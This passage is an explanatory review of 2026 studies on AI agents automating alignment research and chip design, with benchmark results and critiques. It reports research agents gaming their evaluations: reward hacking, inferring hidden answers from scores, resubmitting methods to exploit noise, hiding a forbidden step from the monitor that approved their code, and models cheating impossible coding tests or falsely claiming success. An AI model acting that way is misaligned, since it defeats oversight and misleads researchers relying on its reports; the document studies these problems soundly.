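Testing on unfamiliar questions doesn't reliably expose such shortcuts either. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test questions, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did with the two methods from the chat data. Anthropic maintains that the hacks don't invalidate the results. The best method's success on mathematics supports this, but Anthropic could disqualify only the hacks it noticed.

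This is a greater problem for unattended research than an occasional wrong result. Random errors make some results too low and others too high, but an agent that searches for high scores will tend to find whatever errors raise them. Its highest-scoring results are therefore the most likely to be false, so somebody has to inspect its methods as well as its scores.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, doubt that another agent could do this job yet. They built a test called HackBench, in which an agent has to find where reward hacking occurred in a piece of research. As of October, the agents they tested couldn't do this well enough.

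### Who designs the next test?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can work on without gaming them. If so, how far agents can automate alignment research depends largely on whether they can design the evaluations too.

Li and colleagues had one of Meta's models create benchmarks for research agents. The model could carry out the whole process unaided, but the benchmark it produced was far too easy, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. When a person chose the source material and specified in detail what to measure, the model produced a much harder benchmark about judging replies to peer reviewers, on which Claude scored 65.9. Claude scored 83.1 on a benchmark the model made from a one-sentence instruction on the same subject. The score of 98 comes from a single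 run, and detailed instructions helped less on a second subject. Li and colleagues expect the need for guidance to change as models improve.

Deciding whether a score measures anything that matters for safety is harder still. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) cite the nine-agent experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people choose the target and agents optimise it. People still have to judge whether a high PGR on two small models has any bearing on supervising a far more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues warn that mistakes in such judgements can go unnoticed, and that agents will eventually propose the measures as well as optimise them. A flaw in a measure would then affect every later study that relied on it.

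This is a strong objection to handing over alignment research as a whole, but a much weaker one to what Wen and colleagues did, because people chose the measure, looked for hacks and tested the results on new data. Their experiment shows that agents can take over the search for a better method when people do those other tasks.

No outside group appears to have published a replication, although Anthropic has released the code and datasets and another run would cost about as much as the first. A convincing replication would use a different pair of models, let the human researchers invent methods, and withhold one dataset from both the agents and the humans until they had submitted their final methods. The agents' logs record every failed idea, so whoever runs the replication could also report how many attempts each successful method took.

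## Experiment: agents that repair ten measurable failures, and research that has no score

The agents in the April experiment worked on a single problem. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a larger study in which Anthropic's agents worked on ten. Each was a familiar failure of language models, such as deception or sycophancy, with existing public benchmarks. The agents had to find a way to train the failure out of a small model without making the model worse at other things. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described a similar agent, which reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

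### From proposal to score

For each failure, four agents first searched the literature and wrote up the methods they found as short recipes. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. It read the recipes, the other agents' results and its own notes, searched the web and chose a method.
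2. It wrote a short paper on the method, the reasons it might work, the training data and the settings. The system froze this text before training, so the agent couldn't make up a rationale afterwards.
3. Two AI monitors read the code. One rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model, and the other rejected code that didn't match the paper.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
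5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result on a shared leaderboard.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. In April, some agents had worked out hidden answers from the scores. That was much harder in this experiment because the agents handed in a trained model instead of a list of predictions.

### Headroom closed

Chen and colleagues measure success on each benchmark by the headroom closed, the share of the distance to a perfect score that training covers:

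headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its headroom. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score is the geometric mean of the results, which is the nth root of the product of n results. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If the third benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't get a high score by doing very well on one test and neglecting another.

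| Failure | What the model does | Methods tried | Headroom closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts what it holds to be true when someone puts it under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
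| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
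| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 0.97 from April, because the ceiling then was a score that the same model had reached. Here the ceiling is a perfect score, which a model with a few billion parameters may be unable to reach no matter how well it is trained.

The low figure for sycophancy comes mostly from one benchmark. The best method closed about 68% of the headroom on one of the three benchmarks and 33% on another, which implies only about 8% on the third. The training objective also mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, the agents never got above 6%.

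All ten runs succeeded to some degree, and Chen and colleagues report every method the agents tried. That makes the study much better evidence of a trend than a single success would be. However, for each failure they picked the small model with the most room to improve, so the results don't show how much agents could do for a model that already behaves fairly well.

### Do the repairs hold elsewhere?

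Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents were not told about. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues then chose, for each failure, the leading method that did best on the held-out benchmark and used it to train a second model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains persisted in these larger models.

The last check was Petri, an auditing tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the failure over several turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so it could have missed the same problems as the Claude agents that devised the repairs.

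The audits also show that a benchmark score can overstate a repair. On deception, the winning method closed 82% of the benchmark headroom, but its Petri rating only fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way to the safest rating. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well, at 5.4. On prompt injection, the rating fell much further, from 8.7 to 2.1, though a mid-leaderboard method reached 2.5. In both cases, the audits detected little or no safety gain between the middle of the leaderboard and the top. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each failure, and they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

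Agents that had only one benchmark to improve on found much narrower repairs. In one run on prompt injection, the best method closed 71% of the headroom on the benchmark the agents were improving, but only 2% on a second, and it made performance worse on a third (−12%). Yet it closed 69% on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark from the main study. A method can pass one held-out test and still fail others, which weakens the evidence from the held-out results. The audits and the tests on larger models are useful because they check the repairs in different ways.

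The repairs probably had side effects as well. Anthropic says the agents improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", but its check could rule out only a large loss. The evaluator rejected a method if a capability score fell clearly further than chance would explain, which required a drop of about 11 to 13 points. The score for following precise instructions fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance might explain one such drop, but ten in the same direction suggest that the repairs weakened this ability. In the web version of the study, Chen and colleagues write more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

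A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version closed 48% of the gap on a weighted version of the measure, but it failed a check because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed closed 21.6%. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too much. How much progress agents appear to make therefore depends heavily on the checks for unwanted side effects, which people had to think of in advance.

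### Thirty human ideas

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and they received the same rules and list of benchmarks as the agents. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen's team implemented and scored each idea, but the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas.

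The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the headroom and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. The gap was smaller on deception, where Anthropic says Claude's best method was about 20% ahead of the best human idea. On reward hacking, social bias and power seeking, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

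This comparison sets the agents' best of 44 to 221 attempts against people's best of one to seven. If people and agents had equally good ideas, and their scores followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four only about one. The agents would therefore win easily. Luck in the scoring would also account for part of their lead, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum of about 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards.

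The agents also learned from their scores, while the researchers had only one attempt. One poorly chosen setting can leave a benchmark unimproved and reduce the geometric mean to zero. The five agents took 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, so their first proposals were no better than the best human ones.

In the deception entries, the best human idea and the agents' winning method share the same core idea. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question, using its own neutral answers as the target. The agents added pairs of examples that differed only in that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, which taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read. The human author had described the proposed settings as "starting values to tune", but nobody tuned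 them.

The experiment shows that agents can search cheaply, but it provides very little evidence about whether they have better ideas than researchers. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. At roughly $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for that long cost about $128, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods in numbers that people can't match, and people refine those methods. They add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

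### Human ideas as starting points

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a researcher's idea. In 30 runs, the agents received one human proposal, implemented it as written and then tried to improve it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both sets of runs ended with similar scores. On jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help either. The teams started with a wider range of methods, but within about 20 attempts they had converged on the same few.

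In April, by contrast, different starting directions seemed to help a great deal. The August agents may not have needed them because they began with a survey of published methods, which was itself a form of human guidance. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed a technique that human researchers had published in 2023. A team with the survey but no internet access closed 29.4% of the headroom on sycophancy, compared with 20.7% for a team with neither. These were single runs, and a team with both closed only 23.3%, so much of the difference could be chance.

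Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is reasonable for failures with a large literature, but the experiment can't support it for a problem nobody has published on.

### Repairing a commercial model

In April, a method that agents had found on small models failed on a large one. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having an agent, Claude Sonnet 5, work directly on a large model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its commercial models. The agent could only create training data, not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

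The winning version used about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues note that developers of open models have used between 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons for alignment. Anthropic calls the agent's solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its own production procedure. That comparison is misleading, because the agent had to reduce only the ten failures that the audit measured, while Anthropic's procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might do. A model that scores well on those ten can also have other failures that the audit didn't measure.

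It's also unclear whether the improvement would last. Companies often follow alignment training with extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive it. The experiment also isn't much of a test of whether a weaker model can align a stronger one, because Sonnet 5 and the early Opus are almost equally capable. They score 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability tests. Still, the result is the first sign in this line of work that an agent can make a measurable difference to a model of commercial size.

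### Cheating

After the main runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of them, or 2.4%, for cheating. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or hidden a forbidden step from the monitor that approved their code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

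The true rate may be higher, because the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal in its reasoning that it plans to cheat. It warns that future models may not.

### Research that nobody can score

Choosing a research problem has no clear criteria for success, nor does deciding whether a low deception score means that a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't state the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because then neither the agent nor its reviewer detects the mistake.

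Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on one such task, estimating the probability that the next AI model is safe to deploy. Developers can't measure this directly without putting a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm. They have to infer it from tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the model. Somebody then has to judge how relevant each piece of evidence is and combine the evidence into one estimate.

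Combining sound studies can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, the chance is 30%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce so many papers that reviewers may not notice the common weakness.

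The argument holds even if agents don't sabotage their work. When developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

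Human science has the same weakness, as Bowkis and colleagues admit. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Physics recovered because researchers could be wrong, find out and try again. Safety research on very capable AI may not get a second attempt, because the mistake might be discovered only once a dangerous model is in use.

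This is a convincing reason not to rely on agents for the final judgement about safety. The claim that agents' research will contain more hidden errors than human research is less convincing, because Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurements. A developer could also reduce shared errors by having models from several companies check one another, although those models learn from much of the same text.

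Chen and colleagues cite the argument to support their choice of problems, saying that they can test repairs with a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgement. That is only partly true. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks which look clear-cut contain many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret a conversation. In the deception experiment, for example, the benchmarks and the audit gave different results for how much the repair had achieved, and no further score can settle which is more accurate.

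### Could scored problems unlock the rest?

Wen and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents move on to problems without a score, where people would be the weak teachers. Anthropic gives the example of training Claude to judge how well someone has planned a research project.

Researchers would have difficulty telling whether it worked, because calculating performance gap recovered requires correct answers, which they don't have on a task where human judgement is systematically wrong. They would have to trust that a method that worked on mathematics and chat also works on research plans, although April's best method was only about half as effective on code. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that when training uses an easier task in place of the real one, nobody can measure how well the training carries over without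 some way to evaluate the real task.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, proposes a more gradual route. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at evaluating even without a single score to improve. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, because people can do little more than think about it, but argues that automating the experimental part would help a great deal with the rest. This seems more plausible than jumping directly from scored problems to unscored ones, because people could check the agents' work at each stage, though they would have to keep making the hardest judgements for longer.

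Anthropic also suggests that agents might not need good "research taste", an intuition for which ideas will work, if they can try a huge number of them. The August study supports this, but only for problems with a score. Without a score, people have to pick out the good ideas, so researchers with good taste become more valuable. Africa (2026) expects this in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, arguing that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. In March 2026, Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in this work within 18 months.

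### A test of research taste

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to measure such judgement directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The team used these ratings to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other. The team estimates that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time.

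The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. All the others were within the range of random guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on practical tasks. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little.

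Some of the failures look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models often changed their ratings when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If the overall figure is 60%, it must have done far worse than chance on the other 18 pairs.

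Expert researchers had no consensus for a model to match on most pairs of proposals, which is at least as important as the models' scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strong preferences after discussion, and to 77% when they also required a large difference in ratings.

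In the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that the people could discuss the proposals while the models could not. A member of the team conceded that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and suspected that both people and models could do better with more time. Both objections are fair, and they make the 17-point gap a poor guide to how far models trail a researcher who thinks carefully about a proposal.

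Even a model that always agreed with the researchers would only have learned to predict their preferences, including any mistakes they share. Testing whether a model can tell which research will prove useful requires projects whose outcomes are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and intermediate results of a project that finished after the model's training data ends, and comparing how well the agent and people continue the work.

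## Trials that count failures

Verkor published four chip designs out of "many", and Anthropic described one weekend with one rack of chips, so neither case gives a success rate. A benchmark gives one because its makers choose the tasks in advance, have several agents attempt all of them under the same rules, and publish every result.

Benchmark tasks are less realistic than engineers' work because each needs a clear beginning, a clear end and usually a program that can score the result. This rules out most of the vague specifications and changing requirements that engineers deal with. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that the staff of Epoch AI, a research institute, do in their own jobs. None met the institute's standard for an employee, although two top its general index of AI capabilities.

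Benchmarks also suffer from leakage. Once tasks and solutions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Leakage raises scores, whereas limits on time and computing lower them, because an agent may run out of time on a task it would have finished the next day. Scores on most chip benchmarks from late 2026 are low, so the limits are the bigger worry there.

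### From a specification to a layout

Wong's *IC-Atlas* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents can do what Verkor demonstrated. Six agents received specifications for 24 digital circuits and 9 analog ones, which handle continuously varying signals such as those from a sensor. For each, they had to choose the architecture, design the circuit and produce a layout. Separate programs then tested whether the circuit worked and its layout met the physical rules. The analog tests included simulating the wires' unwanted electrical effects.

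In 396 runs, 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. If each agent attempted each task twice, those rates correspond to 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs. The higher analog rate is surprising because analog design has a reputation for resisting automation, but nine analog tasks are too few to conclude much from the difference.

In the successful runs, agents improved their designs substantially by refining both the architecture and the layout. In the failed runs, agents often did not foresee how a decision at one stage would affect the next, or could not repair a fault they had already diagnosed. Some also lost a design that had worked. To capture this, Wong added a second score that rewards agents for finding a good design early and reduces the reward if many of their saved versions fail the checks. Losing a working design looks like the easiest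 of these failures to fix, since a simple script could keep every version that passes and submit the best one.

A benchmark that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released in October gave even lower results. The best agent, which ran Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. But the makers of a benchmark decide how hard it is, so a chip company can't use either 16.6% or 25% to predict how often an agent would succeed at the company's own work. Comparisons within one benchmark are more useful, because the same agents attempt easier and harder versions of the same job.

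### What a score of 25 means

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparisons of this kind. Four agents wrote RTL for circuits that run small language models. If such a circuit mistakenly stores an intermediate result twice, the current token is still correct, and the error may not appear in the output until several tokens later.

The agents worked on two kinds of task. In twelve tasks, they had to produce a correct design. They debugged it against public tests, and a separate evaluator then tested the submitted version on new data, after resets and with delays from memory. In four other tasks, the agents started with a correct design and had to make it at least 5% faster while using at most 2% more logic. The overall score combines the two:

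score = 100 × c × q

Here c is the share of attempts that led to an accepted design, averaged over the twelve tasks, and q is the share that led to a valid improvement, averaged over the four. For Claude Fable 5.1, c was about 0.52 and q about 0.48, so its score was 25.0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.5, GPT-6 Astra 16.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 16.5. An agent that succeeds half the time at both kinds of task scores 25, so the score makes such an agent look much worse than it is.

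Agents did much better when they could adapt a working accelerator than when they had to build the same circuit from little more than its interfaces and some arithmetic components.

| Language model the circuit runs | Accepted when built from interfaces | Accepted when adapted from a working accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 26.0% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 47.7% |
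| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.5% | 66.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that agents are better at porting designs than at creating new ones. Still, agents built full-size circuits from interfaces in about a third of attempts, which usually meant writing thousands of lines of RTL. Including failed attempts, each accepted design took 46 to 184 agent-hours. At $22 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's April experiment, that would be roughly $1,000 to $4,000. The actual cost depends on the model and the tools, but an engineer would probably cost far more.

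The success rate also depended on what the agents could see while debugging. On three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the reports from the public tests. When the tests reported only wrong outputs, 144 of 384 attempts led to an accepted design. When they also identified the first wrong value in the circuit's memory, the number rose to 295, and the agent-hours per accepted design fell from 13.4 to 6.5. A company can therefore double an agent's success rate without a better model, but somebody first has to write a reference program that specifies every stored value, which is a large part of the verification work for a new kind of chip.

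Time limits account for some of the failures. About a quarter of attempts on the twelve tasks hit a limit before the agent submitted anything. In a related experiment on a smaller circuit, raising all the limits by half increased the acceptance rate on the longest tests from 40% to 59%.

When the agents tried to speed up a correct design, more than a third of attempts ended without a correct one. As in *IC-Atlas*, agents broke something that already worked. GPT-6 Astra had a lower success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from the same company. All four models ran in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, and it may have suited some better than others.

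### Trouble with scripts and floorplans

*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 353 tasks from circuit layout, a later stage of design that the agents in *AIChipBench* did not carry out. The best models scored about 83% on textbook questions, 76% on diagnosing problems in a design and 75% on reading design tools' reports. They did much worse at writing the scripts that operate those tools, where the highest scores were 45.5% for Synopsys's layout tool and 42.2% for Cadence's.

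In about 92% of the failed scripts, the model chose the right command but gave it wrong, missing or inconsistent settings. The models wrote each script in a single attempt. An agent that can run its script, read the error message and consult the manual should catch many of these mistakes, so the low scores are weak evidence of what a complete agent system can do.

Li and colleagues also tested complete systems on the whole sequence from circuit to layout. Without further help, the agents failed at the earliest stages, setting up the project and floorplanning. When the researchers gave them a library of scripts, tuning advice and debugging rules from senior engineers, the agents produced layouts for a small processor, an encryption core and an Ethernet controller. These layouts met their timing targets and broke no design rules, but they were not ready to manufacture because the researchers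 did not run the standard check that a layout still matches its circuit.

The success depended on human labour, because engineers had to write the library from their experience with a particular manufacturing process and tool. Somebody will have to do so again when either changes. But if many projects can share one library, the labour per project still falls a great deal.

Floorplanning is difficult even for agents that can operate the tools. The Nova-Silicon Team (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*, gave agents one crowded industrial design. They had to place 99 macros, which filled about 71% of an L-shaped area, and leave room for the small cells and the wiring. A fixed procedure then placed the cells and estimated how well the result would work. The quality score runs from 0 to 100:

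Q = 100 × c^0.35 × t^0.50 × l^0.10 × s^0.05

The letters stand for component scores between 0 and 1 for wiring congestion, timing, wire length and the area the small cells take up. Because these scores are multiplied together, a high score on one component can't make up for a very low one on another. A layout that scores 0.1 on timing and 0.9 on everything else gets only 30.

| Who made the floorplan | Floorplans | Average score | Best score |
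|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer, in an earlier project | 1 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Nova-SI, the company's own system | 8 | 58.0 | 81.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra with design tools | 4 | 31.2 | 64.8 |
| Four other general agents with design tools | 16 | 15.5 to 22.7 | 39.0 |
| Three agents that could only read and edit files | 12 | 0 to 15.3 | 43.4 |

Access to design tools was enough for general agents to produce legal floorplans, but it did not ensure good ones. None of the 20 runs with the tools produced overlapping macros or macros outside the permitted area, though one run failed to deliver a usable result. Nine of the twelve floorplans from agents without the tools were invalid.

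Nova-Silicon devised the score and built the system that came second to the engineer, so someone else needs to confirm that system's lead over the general agents. The company had less reason to exaggerate the engineer's lead over its own system. But the trial covered only one design, and nobody recorded how long the engineer took. Li and colleagues report a better result for AI on five public test circuits, where a small model with their library matched or beat specialised placement programs on timing, but they did not compare it with an engineer.

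### Kernels for unfamiliar chips

Agents can do better at writing kernels, even for chips that few people have ever programmed. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelCraft*, chose three AI accelerators with unusual or little-used instruction sets. The agents received the documentation and could search it, check their code for errors, run it and compare the output with the correct one. They had 15 to 25 rounds to get each kernel right. GPT-5.2, the best of the four models, produced these results:

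| Chip | Basic operations | Combinations of operations | Whole blocks of a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLENA | 37 of 50 | 18 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Google's Coral NPU | 34 of 60 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| AMD's NPU | 16 of 60 | 3 of 35 | 0 of 15 |

Overall, it succeeded in 55% of cases on PLENA, 47% on Coral and 17% on AMD's chip. Nie and colleagues attribute part of the gap to documentation, since the agents' instructions for PLENA were almost three times as long as those for AMD's chip. On Coral, the best kernels ran two to eight times as fast as the compiler's versions of some operations, but on AMD's chip the gains were small or absent.

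Success fell sharply as the kernels became larger. Only one of 120 attempts at a whole block worked across all four models and all three chips. These models are several generations old, so the zeros in the last column are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

A newer benchmark suggests that agents still have trouble with unfamiliar hardware. *KernelShift* (2026) reports that on Arm processors, the stronger agents match or beat commercially used kernels when working with long-established instructions, but struggle with SME2, a newer extension that requires a different way of programming. The SME2 evidence covers only 20 kernels, because experts have written few good ones to compare against. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's coming port to AMD's newer chips may be harder than the weekend port.

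### How a low success rate can produce a striking demonstration

A low benchmark score and an impressive demonstration of the same agent can both be accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 25% of independent attempts. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.75^8, or about 10%, so eight attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success. If a reliable checker picks out a successful one, a company has a finished design to show. The same agent would score 25% on a benchmark that counts every attempt.

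But real attempts are not independent, because runs of the same model share its gaps in knowledge and are likely to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. An average success rate of 25% can also mean that the agent always succeeds at a quarter of the tasks and never at the rest, in which case eight attempts are no better than one.

In *PDAGENT-BENCH*, GPT-5.5 got 45.5% of the scripts for Synopsys's tool right on the first try. With five tries, it got 58.0% right at least once. That figure would have been 95% if every script had been equally hard and the attempts independent.

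Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having agents attempt exactly the same task three times. The agents succeeded in roughly 60% of attempts at these tasks. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, about 46 of the 64 sets of three would have contained both successes and failures, but only 26 did. In the other 38, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time. Repetition helps with tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, but an agent that keeps failing needs better tools or a person's help.

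The calculation also assumes that the checker is fast and makes no mistakes. This is often nearly true for kernels, because a program can compare the output with a known answer, but it is much less true for circuits. A single pass of testing and synthesis on one of the smaller *AIChipBench* designs takes 162 minutes, so checking eight candidates one after another would take nearly 22 hours.

A checker that misses faults does more damage when few designs are correct. Wang and colleagues planted 48 known faults in circuits. Their full evaluator caught 43, but the public tests that agents could see caught only three. If a quarter of an agent's designs are correct, and the evaluator accepts all of those plus 10% of the faulty ones, about 77% of the accepted designs are correct. If only 5% of the agent's designs are correct, the same evaluator accepts almost twice as many faulty designs as correct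 ones. Passing a checker as weak as the public tests would be almost no evidence that a design is correct. These figures may be pessimistic, because the planted faults may have been subtler than most of the errors agents make.

The researchers tested 69 accepted designs on further inputs, and 45 failed at least once, although 96% of the individual tests passed. Most failures came from slow memory, resets or a partly filled memory, conditions a finished product would encounter all the time.

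Mathematical proof offers a stronger check than simulation because it can cover every possible input. But proof tools can often show only that a property holds for a limited number of clock cycles. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026) describes an agent that extends such proofs to any number of cycles by adding intermediate facts for the tool to prove first. The researchers tested it on 587 properties, including some from commercial GPUs and processors. Human experts had written or reviewed those properties. The researchers say that their agent does not automate sign-off, the final approval of a design. Sign-off would require a complete set of properties, because a proof covers only the requirements that someone has written down.

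Chip companies therefore can't yet start a thousand agents on a processor and manufacture whichever version passes. They can do something similar for a kernel or a single cell, and the most convincing successes have come from those jobs.

### How long a task agents can finish

A success rate at one date can't show whether agents are improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has followed successive models for longer than any of the chip benchmarks, using mostly software tasks. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

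p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 33% chance on a 24-hour task. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the agent runs, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

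*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon (the task length at which a model fails half the time) of about 12 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving too few failures to estimate the horizon precisely.

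METR had too few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours made with that set as unreliable.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the horizon may reflect uneven progress in ability.

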